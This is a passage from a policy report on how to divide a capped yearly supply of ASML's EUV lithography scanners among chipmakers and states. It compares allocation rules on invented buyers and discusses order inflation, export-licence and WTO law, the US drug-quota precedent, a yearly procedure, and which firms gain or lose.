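The result fails a basic fairness test in Thomson's survey, that a buyer with a larger claim should not get less than one with a smaller claim. D ordered eight scanners and gets 2.4, while E ordered seven and gets 4.8. Whether this is a defect depends on what counts as a claim. If a firm's claim comes from its existing fabs, then E's claim is twice as strong as D's, and the orders only show how many scanners each firm can use.

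Orders still need to be an upper limit, though. If A had ordered only 20 scanners, its share of 26.4 would be 6.4 more than it could use. The regulator would have to give A 20 and divide the other 28 among the remaining buyers.

Suppose the regulator also holds back 10% of the cap, or 4.8 scanners, for newcomers. The incumbents divide the other 43.2, and A's allocation falls from 26.4 to 23.8. F takes the four it ordered. If the remaining 0.8 goes back to the incumbents at once, A ends up with 24.2.

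If the reserve were open to any new fab, most of it could go to A. Suppose ten of A's orders are for new buildings abroad, and the regulator divides the reserve between those ten orders and F's four. A gets 3.4 scanners from the reserve and F gets 1.4. That brings A's total to 27.2, more than it would have had without any reserve.

### Dividing among host states first

The fifth rule divides the cap first among the states that have fabs, according to their installed scanners, and then among the firms in each state. *Streaming problems as (multi-issue) claims problems* (2024) describes a similar family of two-stage rules, which can use one method to divide among groups and another to divide among the claimants in each group.

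In the example, A wants 22 scanners for Taiwan, eight for the United States and two for Japan. B wants 15 for South Korea and three for the United States, and C wants all 16 for South Korea. D wants four each for the United States and Japan. E wants all seven for the United States, and F wants all four for Japan.

| Host | Share of installed base | Quota | Ordered | After reassigning unused quota |
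|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 50% | 24.0 | 22 | 22.0 |
| South Korea | 30% | 14.4 | 31 | 16.6 |
| United States | 13% | 6.2 | 22 | 7.2 |
| Japan | 4% | 1.9 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Europe | 3% | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Taiwan's quota is two scanners larger than its orders, and Europe has a quota but no orders. About 3.4 scanners therefore go unclaimed, while American fabs get 6.2 of the 22 they want. If the unclaimed scanners weren't reassigned, only about 44.6 would be delivered. The last column divides the unclaimed scanners among the three states whose quotas are smaller than their orders, in proportion to their installed bases.

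If each state then splits its quota in proportion to orders, A gets 25.1 scanners, B 9.0, C 8.6, D 2.2, E 2.3 and F 0.9. A's total is close to the 26.4 it gets when firms hold the allowances. E gets less than half of what it gets under that rule, because all its fabs are in the United States.

The effect on where the scanners go is larger. If firms held allowances by installed base and spread their scanners across countries in proportion to their orders, American fabs would get 14.2 scanners. Under host-state quotas they would get 7.2, about half as many, although the firms building in the United States have plenty of scanners elsewhere.

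A could also use Taiwan's spare quota itself by moving two of its American orders to Taiwan. It would then get 24 scanners there and lose less than one elsewhere. That would work against governments that want to reduce advanced chipmaking in Taiwan.

### Rounding to whole scanners

ASML can only deliver whole scanners, so fractional shares must be rounded, usually by the largest-remainder method. Each buyer gets the whole number in its share, and any remaining machines go one each to the buyers with the largest fractions. *Optimal rounding under integer constraints* (2015) finds that its own method for staying as close as possible to the target shares gives the same allocation.

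Under the proportional rule, the whole-number parts of the shares add up to 46. The two remaining scanners go to E, whose share was 3.95, and D, whose share was 4.52, which makes the final division 18, 10, 9, 5, 4 and 2. Under the installed-base rule, the three remaining scanners go to C, E and B.

The other two order-based rules produce ties. Under equal awards, two scanners are left over for A, B and C, whose shares all have a fraction of 0.67. Thomson notes that when goods are indivisible, two claimants with identical claims cannot always get the same amount, and that a natural standard is then to let their amounts differ by at most one unit. The regulator could draw lots or rotate, so that each of the three gets ten scanners in two years out of three and nine in the other. Under equal losses, two scanners are left over for five firms whose shares all have a fraction of 0.4. An extra scanner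 hardly matters to A, which already has 25, but without it E gets no new scanners.

The order of the steps matters too. If the regulator rounded the host-state quotas before removing the unused ones, Europe would get the last machine despite having no orders, because its quota of 1.44 has a slightly larger fractional part than South Korea's 14.40. South Korea, which is about 17 scanners short, would miss out.

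Largest-remainder rounding can also take a scanner away from a firm when the cap rises, which would give the firm good reason to complain. Under the proportional rule with a cap of 54, E's share is 4.45 and it gets five scanners. If the cap rises to 55, E's share rises to 4.53, but the fractional parts of A's and B's shares rise faster and overtake E's, so E gets only four.

Carrying fractions forward avoids most of this. D's share under the installed-base rule is 2.4 scanners a year. If that were rounded separately each year, D would get two a year, or ten over five years. With fractions carried forward, it would get 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, for the full 12.

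### What happens when a buyer inflates its order

So far every firm has ordered what it needs. Now suppose C still needs 16 scanners but orders 32, and nobody else changes anything.

| Rule | C orders 16 | C orders 32 | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9.0 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Equal awards | 9.7 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 9.4 | 20.7 | 11.3 |
| Installed base | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Host-state quotas, then by orders | 8.6 | 11.3 | 2.7 |

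C gains most from exaggerating under the equal-losses rule, where it gets more scanners than it can use and D and E get none. Under the proportional rule, C gets almost what it actually wanted, and everyone else gets fewer. Under host-state quotas, the exaggeration affects only South Korea's share, so B alone loses scanners to C.

The others would presumably respond, and if all six doubled their orders, the proportional shares would return to where they started and ASML would have learned nothing about what anyone needs. Under equal losses, the same doubling would give A 36 scanners, four more than it wanted, and D, E and F none. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) models retailers ordering from a supplier short of capacity. In that model, proportional or equal-loss allocation may have no stable outcome,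 in which case a buyer can justify any order above its needs, however large. Under equal awards, each buyer orders what it wants.

In a companion paper, however, Lariviere and Cachon show that no rule both makes buyers order truthfully and maximises their total profit. In the scanner example, equal awards give A less than a third of its order even if A would make the best use of the machines.

Equal awards are also easier to game than the table suggests. If D doubles its order from eight to 16, it gets 9.25 scanners instead of 8. A firm that needs only eight has no use for the extra 1.25, which is why Lariviere and Cachon's buyers don't exaggerate their orders. But if D could resell the allowances at €80 million each, as in the earlier auction example, it would earn €100 million by exaggerating. A could gain more by splitting into two affiliates. If each ordered 16 scanners, they would get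 14.8 between them, compared with 9.67 for A alone. So this rule needs limits on resale and a strict test of which buyers are affiliated.

There is good evidence that chipmakers order equipment they never buy. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004) covers about 3,000 provisional orders that one very large chipmaker placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% became firm orders. Some of the rest must have reflected honest changes of plan, since the orders were not binding and ran up to two years ahead. But the chipmaker cancelled more often with suppliers that had delivered late, and suppliers took longer to deliver after a run of cancellations, especially when demand was high. Provisional orders would therefore be a very poor basis for dividing a capped supply. ASML's signed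 orders would be better, though firms can inflate those too.

A penalty for false claims is the obvious answer. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, work out how large it has to be by calculating how much a claimant gains from a small increase in its claim. For the proportional rule the gain is

cap × everyone else's orders / (all orders)²

which is 0.35 of a scanner for A and 0.54 for F. At €80 million per allowance, one false order is worth about €28 million to A and €43 million to F. The €20 million deposit suggested earlier for new fabs would therefore be too small, even if the firm always lost it. Under equal losses, the gain is 0.8 of a scanner for each of the five firms that receive any.

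Zumer and colleagues also include the cost of proving an honest claim, because a buyer will under-report if proof costs more than it brings in. They find that the proportional rule can guarantee honesty in every case only if proof is free and the penalty is at least the full value of the false claim. This worst-case result seems less serious here, since documenting a cleanroom and customer contracts costs far less than €28 million. The rule that works under the widest range of costs gives each of six buyers at least a sixth of its order and otherwise equalises losses. In this example A would get 24.9 scanners and F 0.7, and the penalty would still have to be five-sixths of an allowance's value.

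Catching false orders is harder than setting the penalty for them. When the cap cuts every order, a firm that needed 16 scanners but asked for 32 accepts all 15 it receives and has none to cancel. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML's customers keep raising their forecasts. Some of that is surely real demand, but an outsider could not tell how much from the orders alone. The regulator would have to compare each order with the buyer's buildings and contracts, or use a rule that depends less on orders.

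### How many scanners each choice moves

The table below gives the results in whole scanners when everyone orders honestly. Ties go to the buyer with the larger order, and states and incumbents share any unused quota.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 32 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Proportional to orders | 18 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
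| Equal losses | 26 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Installed base | 26 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Installed base with a 10% reserve | 24 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Host-state quotas | 25 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Switching from equal awards to equal losses reallocates 18 of the 48 scanners, more than switching between any other two rules, and nearly all of them go to A, the largest buyer. Equal awards would cut A's order by more than two-thirds, and neither A nor its government seems likely to agree to that.

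Leaving out equal awards, the two rules that differ most are proportional division and equal losses. Switching from the first to the second moves ten machines between firms. A gains eight and B two, while D and E lose four each and F loses two. Replacing proportional division with shares of the installed base moves nine. A again gains eight and E gains one, while C loses four, D three and F two. Switching from firm shares to host-state quotas moves five machines between firms and rather more between countries, and the reserve moves four. Rounding changes each firm's result by less than one scanner.

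B gets between 9 and 12 scanners under every rule, so it has little reason to argue over which rule is chosen. The main dispute is between A and the smaller firms, and for C it is almost entirely about whether its recent orders count.

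## Legal authority and the yearly procedure

The Dutch government comes closest to being able to impose a division of EUV scanners, because it controls ASML's exports. The United States has some power because the machines contain American parts. An international body could set the shares, but it would depend on these two governments to enforce them.

### Dutch export licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, lists all scanners that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, including EUV scanners. Each member decides for itself whether to allow a sale, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's early-2023 analysis, *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* requires exporters to get a licence from their home country before sending a listed item out of the European Union.

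The Dutch authorities can refuse or revoke a licence. The regulation also mentions licences with quantity limits, so one for 13 scanners would not be a new type of licence.

Dutch licensing already keeps EUV scanners out of China, but rationing sales to Taiwan or South Korea would be new. Governments normally refuse a licence because of what the buyer might do with the item, whereas the minister would refuse TSMC only because its allowances had run out. The EU's dual-use regulation requires member states to consider their treaty obligations, along with security policy, end use and the risk of diversion, so a ratified treaty would make such a refusal much easier to defend. Without one, TSMC or ASML could argue in a Dutch court that the minister was using security law to manage a market. They could also cite the EU's general rules on exports, which forbid quantity limits unless an exception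 such as public security applies.

American export controls offer a partial precedent. After restricting chipmaking tools for China in October 2022, the United States gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their fabs there. Alan Estevez, then a senior Commerce Department official, said in February 2023 that the next step would probably be a cap on the level those fabs could grow to. The cap would have used licences to limit how advanced trusted firms' chips could be, but only at their fabs in China.

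The Dutch can extend their controls quickly. The minister can create a national control list by ministerial order, according to the Dutch law firm Kneppelhout. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) announced one such extension, to some measuring and inspection equipment. The national list shows that the Netherlands can control items outside the Wassenaar list, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* holds that it cannot. The minister might use the list to control speed upgrades, since EU law counts sending software abroad electronically as an export.

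Refusing a licence can stop a delivery but cannot compel one, so the scheme would also need to oblige ASML to supply allowance holders on reasonable terms. Otherwise, a chipmaker's allowance would be worth little if ASML preferred to sell to someone else.

### Deliveries inside the EU

Deliveries within the Netherlands do not need an export licence, and deliveries to other EU countries rarely do. Goods moving between member states need a licence only if they are on a short list, which includes most nuclear-related goods, according to *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items* by the Austrian economy ministry (BMWET). EUV scanners do not appear to be on it. The Dutch national list also exempts transfers within the EU, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*.

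ASML could therefore supply Intel's fab in Ireland outside the cap. Few scanners go to EU fabs today, but a cap would give chipmakers a strong reason to build there. Ten uncapped scanners for a new fab in Dresden would raise total supply 15% above a 65-unit cap.

A chipmaker could also try to move a scanner out of the EU later. If an Irish company exported it, Ireland would issue the licence. The Netherlands could ask Ireland to refuse on security grounds, but the regulation gives the two governments only ten working days to consult, and Ireland could ignore the request. The Netherlands can block the simplest version of this by requiring a licence when ASML knows a scanner is only passing through another member state.

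Adding EUV scanners to the short list would cover Ireland and Germany but not the Netherlands. A Dutch law requiring an allowance for every ASML delivery would cover all three countries, but it would restrict trade within the EU, and the Dutch government would have to justify that on security grounds. An EU law would be safer and treat all member states alike.

### American parts and a treaty body

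The United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made machines that contain American parts. Its foreign direct product rule extends that claim to some goods made abroad with American technology. Washington could also use ordinary export licences for parts. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so limiting their export would limit the number of finished scanners.

| Scanner's destination | Dutch export licence | US control of the finished scanner | US control of the light source |
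|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea or Japan | Required | Possible | Possible |
| United States | Required | None, because it is an import | Possible |
| Ireland or Germany | Normally not required | Possible | Possible |
| Netherlands | Not required | Possible | Possible |

Controlling light sources would close the gap inside the EU, but it is a crude method. ASML also needs parts to repair scanners that the cap is not meant to cover, and limiting parts would not determine which chipmaker gets the finished machine.

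Relying mainly on American export controls would also put Washington in charge of approving its allies' purchases while American fabs competed for the same scanners. *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes how sensitive allied governments already are about American export rules, including the disputed bills on chipmaking tools. It also reports that the US export control bureau has lost many experienced staff. American controls would work better as a backstop than as the main system.

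A treaty body could publish one list of allowances each year, and the Dutch and American governments could agree to license only deliveries that matched it. This would be much faster than having MIRI's proposed council approve each transfer by consensus. The EU would probably have to sign the treaty alongside the Netherlands, because the EU sets trade policy for its members.

### Trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China and Taiwan. Its Article XI generally forbids export quotas but allows export taxes. In 2014, China lost a WTO case over its quotas on rare earths and two other groups of minerals. China had defended the quotas as conservation measures, but they favoured Chinese users over foreign ones. A scanner cap that exempted fabs in the EU would invite the same objection.

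Article XIII covers how a country should divide a quota among its trading partners. Each partner's share should be as close as possible to what it would have had without the restriction. Governments can agree on the shares or base them on a representative past period. The article mainly concerns imports, but its principles also cover export restrictions as far as applicable.

Shares based on recent deliveries or genuine orders would meet this test fairly well, unlike shares based on GDP or population. Giving China no scanners would also fail it, because Chinese chipmakers would have bought some if governments had let them.

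The parties would therefore need an exception, and Article XXI is the obvious one. It lets a country take action that it considers necessary for its essential security, including "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". WTO panels have ruled on how far governments can judge this for themselves:

| Case | Measure | Panel's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Limits on goods crossing Russia | Panels can check whether an emergency exists. One did, and Russia won. |
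| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Measures against a Qatari broadcaster | An emergency existed, but it did not excuse failing to prosecute a pirate channel. |
| China and others against the United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | Global overcapacity was not a serious enough emergency. |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | Rules on labelling goods from Hong Kong | Tension over Hong Kong was not serious enough either. |

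The Saudi case concerned a nearly identical exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed them. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings are not binding.

On this reading, Article XXI would be easier to use against China than against Taiwan or South Korea. The EU would have trouble showing an emergency in its relations with Taiwan. It could argue that dangerous AI threatens every country, but the panels looked for something close to conflict between states, which a shared technological risk is not.

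A better solution is for the parties to promise not to challenge the cap, since only governments can bring WTO cases. WTO members could also grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds. Article XXI also protects measures that carry out UN Security Council obligations, but China and the United States could each veto a resolution. If China stayed outside the agreement and complained, the EU could not stall the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, because the EU and China have both joined an interim arrangement for appeals.

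### Competition law and signed contracts

Competition law treats the same division of scanners differently depending on who chose it. Belfield lists agreements between competitors, abuse of a dominant position and state aid among the main concerns, and a scanner cap could raise all three.

If TSMC, Samsung and the other main buyers agreed among themselves how to share ASML's output, they would probably be running an illegal cartel. If a government imposed the same shares and left the firms no choice, EU competition law would generally not hold them responsible. The firms would have much less protection if officials merely approved a split the firms had negotiated. Chipmakers should therefore send their claims separately to the regulator and not see one another's figures.

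Firms may be sued even when a government did order their conduct. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and limiting exports, and the makers replied that Chinese law required them to do so. An American appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021. A treaty could spare chipmakers such a long lawsuit by stating that the shares are compulsory.

ASML's legal position would be more difficult if it chose the shares alone, because it is a monopolist. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyer, much more sharply than to its regular customers. The European Commission ruled that BP had abused its dominant position, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 1978 because ABG had been only an occasional customer. ASML could probably favour regular customers over newcomers on similar grounds, but it would need a good reason to cut Samsung's deliveries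 more sharply than TSMC's.

Free scanner allowances could count as state aid. In 2011 the Court of Justice decided that the Netherlands had given aid to large emitters by handing them free tradable permits for nitrogen oxides. Auctioning scanner allowances would largely avoid this problem.

The effect on signed contracts depends on their terms, which ASML and its customers keep confidential. Given its experience with China, ASML has probably made delivery conditional on a licence. If a contract does not cover the issue, the UN convention on international sales may apply. It excuses a seller from damages if an obstacle beyond the seller's control prevents delivery and the seller could not reasonably have expected it when signing. The buyer can usually still cancel and get its money back. ASML would find it harder to use this defence for contracts signed after governments announced a cap.

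If a cap blocks some deliveries, someone must also decide which customers wait. American sales law requires a seller in this position to divide its supply in a fair and reasonable way, a standard that leaves much room for dispute. A government list of allowances would settle most of these disputes.

### The American drug quotas

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has divided a capped supply of controlled drugs among companies every year for decades. It limits the national production of each drug in the two most tightly controlled classes, which include morphine and amphetamine. It then gives quotas to the firms that make the raw ingredient and to those that turn it into medicines.

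GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015), an audit for the US Congress, found that the DEA missed its deadlines for answering manufacturers every year from 2001 to 2014. The DEA blamed a lack of staff. An estimated 44% of the DEA's records for 2011 and 10% of those for 2012 also contained errors.

Manufacturers that reported quota-related shortages said late decisions had caused the shortages or made them worse. This is plausible, but quotas cannot explain most of the increase in shortages. Of 168 shortages of controlled drugs between 2001 and mid-2013, 43% involved drugs that had no quotas. Shortages in the two largest groups of drugs without quotas lasted nearly a year on average, about as long as shortages of drugs with quotas. Reported shortages of all drugs also rose, from 64 in 2006 to 255 in 2011.

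The timing has not improved much. The DEA proposed its 2026 quotas on 28 November 2025, allowed about two weeks for comments and received 5,044 of them (DEA, *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances*, 2026). The final quotas did not take effect until 5 January. A government shutdown was partly to blame for the short comment period, but the proposal for 2027 also came in November (Angell, *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027 While Previewing Separate Marijuana Proposal*, 2026). The DEA was still adjusting some 2026 quotas later that month (Angell, *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026*, 2026).

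Wosińska and Graham (2026), in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, criticise the design of the quota system as well as its delays. The DEA releases quotas in instalments and makes thousands of separate decisions for a few dozen substances. It also estimates need partly from past sales, so when a quota holds sales down, the next year's quota can fall further below what patients need. Wosińska and Graham recommend letting firms carry over unused quota, which GAO noted the rules did not allow.

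A scanner regulator would have far fewer decisions to make, since sixty-five deliveries a year would require little more than one licence a week. But the regulator could repeat the baseline mistake if it cut a chipmaker's share because a late cleanroom had reduced that chipmaker's deliveries the year before. Fixing percentage shares for several years would prevent this.

The DEA also has conflicting duties to prevent drug abuse and keep patients supplied. Wosinska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* for moving the quotas to the Food and Drug Administration. For scanners, it would be sensible to separate the officials who set the cap from those who run the yearly allocation, so that a dispute over one firm's share did not reopen the cap.

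### One yearly cycle

A regulator that announced each year's shares the previous December would be far too late, given how early chipmakers order scanners. The cycle has to start about two years before the deliveries. For scanners due in 2030, it could run as follows:

| When | Step | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Announce the 2030 cap, with provisional caps for 2031 and 2032 | ASML has confirmed its planned output and each model's speed |
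| February to April 2028 | Collect and audit claims | Claims match ASML's order book, the state of each building and the buyer's real owner |
| May 2028 | Assign allowances | The total equals the cap, including two units held back for appeals |
| June to August 2028 | Hear appeals | Every appeal has a decision, and any units left over go to the other buyers |
| Mid-2029 to the end of 2030 | License each shipment | The buyer and site match the allowance, and the cleanroom is nearly ready |
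| 2030 and 2031 | Confirm installation | The scanner has passed its acceptance test at the licensed site |
| May 2029, and 18 months after each delivery | Reclaim what is unused | Each allowance has an order, and each scanner is printing wafers for sale |

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls on computing power to a tax system, in which employers withhold tax from wages and auditors check the accounts later. Licensing is like withholding because it stops an excess delivery before it happens, and confirming installation is like the audit.

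Licences should be issued well after the allowances. EU export licences normally last up to two years, so one issued in June 2028 could expire before a scanner shipped in late 2030. Licences for large projects can last four years and might suit a fab opening in phases. Buyers would need assurance in the meantime, so the government should promise to license every delivery with a valid allowance unless a new security problem arises.

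Some shares will be wrong because they are fixed two years ahead and demand can change within months. Sales through the public auction described earlier could correct many of these errors. An allowance reclaimed in May 2029 would come too late for most new orders, but ASML could bring forward a machine that another buyer had ordered for 2031.

The yearly cycles would overlap, so in early 2030 the regulator would be auditing claims for 2032, licensing shipments for 2030 and checking scanners from 2029. If the parties fixed the main percentages for several years, the yearly audit would mostly cover the new-entrant reserve and transfers between firms. If a cap were agreed in early 2027, the full procedure could apply only from 2029, and deliveries before then would depend on the rules for open orders.

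### Administrative failures and their signs

Besides inflated baselines and claims for unbuilt fabs, the yearly procedure could fail in several ways:

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shell buyers | No process engineers or etching machines on order, and the same directors or lender as a large chipmaker | Add the claim to that of the firm in control |
| Scanners left in crates | Customs records show an arrival, but ASML has no installation team booked | Withhold the owner's next allowances |
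| Late changes of destination | Requests to amend licences shortly before shipment, especially towards states that have used up their quotas | Require a new licence and an allowance from the new host state |
| Endless appeals | The same firms appeal every year, and disputes tie up a growing part of the cap | Set a final deadline and compensate later winners with future allowances |
| Late decisions | ASML has to plan production before it knows the shares | Apply the previous year's percentages automatically |

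ASML's service records would expose most shell buyers and idle scanners. Changes of destination are harder to judge. A chipmaker may need to send a scanner to Japan because its Arizona cleanroom is behind schedule. But if it knows officials will approve any change, it can claim a scanner under whichever state has spare quota and choose the real site later. An individual EU export licence names one end user, so the Dutch authorities would at least learn of a change of owner before shipment.

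Appeals are probably the hardest problem to contain. Under Dutch law, a company directly affected by a decision normally has six weeks to object and can then go to court. An objection does not usually suspend the decision, but a judge can suspend it. The table's three-month limit would therefore need its own legislation.

In a 2016 case about a gaming arcade in Vlaardingen, the Dutch Council of State held that an authority with a limited number of permits must give everyone interested a real chance to compete for them. Rapidus could use this principle to challenge shares based on past purchases. The Dutch parliament could reduce the risk of such a challenge by writing the formula into law, which would leave firms to dispute mainly the regulator's figures.

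A court should be able to correct a mistake without stopping every delivery. If a chipmaker won three units on appeal and the regulator had held back only two for appeals, the chipmaker could receive the third from the following year's cap. The other buyers would keep their machines, and ASML would not have to change its production plan.

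## Who gains, who loses and who would support a cap

A cap makes EUV scanners worth more than ASML charges, and the rules for dividing them determine who collects the difference. No government or chipmaker appears to have taken a public position on such a cap, so this section infers their interests from what they buy, from their disputes over prices and export controls, and from the earlier example, in which a cap allowed only 48 of the 85 scanners buyers ordered.

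### Who collects the scarcity rent

The scarcity rent on one scanner is

scarcity rent = value of the scanner to the marginal buyer − ASML's price

The marginal buyer is the one that would drop out first if scanners became slightly more expensive. Suppose that under a cap of 48 scanners a year, this buyer would pay up to €330 million for one and ASML charges €230 million. The rent is then €100 million a scanner, or €4.8 billion a year. The rent per scanner is higher than in the earlier auction example because this cap is tighter.

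| Arrangement | Chipmakers (€ billion) | Governments (€ billion) | ASML (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowances, ASML's price fixed | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Auction, ASML's price fixed | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Free allowances, ASML raises its price by €50 million | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Free allowances or auction, ASML raises its price by €100 million | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

ASML and TSMC are already contesting this rent, even without a cap. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Seeks Higher Tool Prices as TSMC Pushes Back* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by The Information that ASML wanted higher prices and TSMC was resisting. TSMC's position comes from The Information's report, while ASML's is on record. Dassen told analysts that customers had in effect paid for faster machines and received better imaging and better alignment between layers for free, and ASML now wants payment for those improvements too. Bits&Chips'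 *ASML raises tool prices on soaring chip ASPs* quotes him on the chance "to capture a larger share of that value".

TSMC has good reasons to resist higher scanner prices. Its plans up to about 2030 depend on low-NA scanners, so an increase would reduce what it saves by avoiding high-NA, and terms agreed now could apply to dozens or even hundreds of later machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. With a 10% rise on 30 scanners, TSMC would pay ASML about €700 million more a year.

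Signed orders already have an agreed price, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. If a cap began in 2027, chipmakers with such orders would therefore keep most of the rent at first, and ASML could take more of it later.

ASML's profits suggest that it is already getting some of the rent. Its gross margin reached 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), which is within the 56% to 60% that ASML had forecast for 2030. However, higher volumes and a better product mix probably explain part of the increase.

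Chipmakers have no alternative to ASML for EUV scanners, but they can pass some of their costs on. TSMC planned to charge 5% to 10% more for advanced wafers from 2026, partly to pay for new fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, expects the costs to eventually reach Nvidia, Apple and other buyers of advanced chips. Hsiao also expects Chinese chipmakers to suffer most from ASML's increases because they have the fewest alternatives, and some of them have reportedly accepted 10% more for older DUV machines.

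### What ASML and its suppliers would lose

ASML's EUV system sales were €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Dividing by the 48 machines in its accounts gives an average of €242 million. Four of those were high-NA machines, which cost about €350 million each, so the other 44 averaged about €232 million. Heise gives a lower range for low-NA machines, €170 million to €200 million, but SK Hynix's recent contract works out at about €230 million each, so the higher average seems more realistic. A cut from 85 low-NA scanners to 48 would therefore cost ASML

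(85 − 48) × €232 million ≈ €8.6 billion

a year in sales. At €170 million a machine, the loss would be €6.3 billion. The higher figure is about a fifth of the €43 billion to €45 billion that ASML (2026) expected in July to sell in the whole of 2026. At a gross margin of 56%, it would cost the company about €4.8 billion in gross profit.

Service income would make up for a little of this. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of all sales. Chipmakers that could not get new scanners would probably buy more speed upgrades for the ones they already have.

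ASML could recover the whole loss by raising its price by about €100 million a scanner, which equals all of the rent in the example. But it could already choose to sell 48 scanners at a much higher price rather than 85, without a cap, and it has chosen to expand by about 30% a year. It may be protecting its relations with customers or discouraging them from financing a competitor, but either way it seems to expect to earn more in the long run by selling more. ASML would probably prefer no cap under any of the rules, and would fight hardest against one that also limited its prices.

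ASML's suppliers would be worse off than ASML, because they are paid for parts and a higher scanner price would not bring them more orders. ASML (2025) reports 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. Carl Zeiss in Germany, the only maker of ASML's EUV optics, has been expanding to keep up with demand. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, largely to pay for that expansion, according to an unsigned post on longform.social, which is a weak source. If the amount is right, a cap would leave Zeiss with spare capacity and a large debt to ASML.

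### The chipmakers

Chipmakers lose new scanners under a cap but can charge more for the chips they make on all of their scanners, old and new. The effect on a chipmaker's revenue is

revenue with the cap / revenue without it = (1 + rise in chip prices) × (its scanners with the cap / its scanners without it)

The world has about 380 EUV scanners. After one year, it would have 465 without a cap and 428, or 8% fewer, with a cap of 48 new scanners. The table applies the formula to the six invented buyers in the earlier example, assuming this shortfall raises chip prices by 8%.

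| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to orders | +2% | −1% | −6% | −4% | +1% | −46% |
| Equal awards | −2% | −1% | −6% | +8% | +8% | +8% |
| Equal losses | +5% | +1% | −6% | −20% | −9% | −100% |
| Installed base | +5% | −1% | −14% | −16% | +3% | −100% |
| Installed base with a 10% reserve | +4% | −2% | −14% | −16% | +1% | +8% |
| Host-state quotas | +5% | −2% | −6% | −16% | −4% | −73% |

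The calculation treats all scanners as equally fast, assumes that memory and logic prices rise by the same amount, and leaves out the money firms save by buying fewer machines. It still gives a reasonable idea of who might prefer a cap, because the invented buyers roughly resemble the real ones.

TSMC resembles A, the large foundry, and would gain under every rule except equal awards. It already has about half of the world's scanners, so it would gain more from higher chip prices than it would lose from receiving fewer new scanners. TSMC would do best with free allowances based on installed scanners or wafer output, and a limit on ASML's prices. It is expanding as fast as it can and has said nothing to suggest that it wants a cap. But each chipmaker has to expand if its rivals do, so TSMC's building plans don't show how it would respond to a cap on all chipmakers.

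Samsung resembles B, which nearly breaks even under every rule. It would gain slightly under the equal-losses rule, and under most of the other rules if chip prices rose by about 10% to 11%. Its support would probably depend more on ASML's prices and what the South Korean government wanted.

SK Hynix is in a similar position to C and would lose under all six rules. To break even, it would need memory prices to rise by 15% if it got nine scanners and by 26% if it got five. Such increases are possible in a shortage, since memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS. A rule that honours existing orders and then bases shares on recent deliveries is the most likely to make SK Hynix better off.

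Micron's position is closest to D's. Micron would clearly gain under equal awards, but TSMC would be unlikely to accept them. Proportional division would benefit Micron if memory prices rose by more than about 13%, and a separate pool for memory might also help it.

Intel is most like E because it already has many scanners relative to the number it wants to buy. It would gain from shares based on installed scanners, but would lose under host-state quotas if most of its new machines were for American fabs. A low exchange rate for high-NA scanners would also help it.

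Rapidus, like F, would probably not grow under most rules. But if a reserve were large enough to fill its whole order, Rapidus would be better off than with no cap, because it would get every scanner it wanted while its competitors got fewer.

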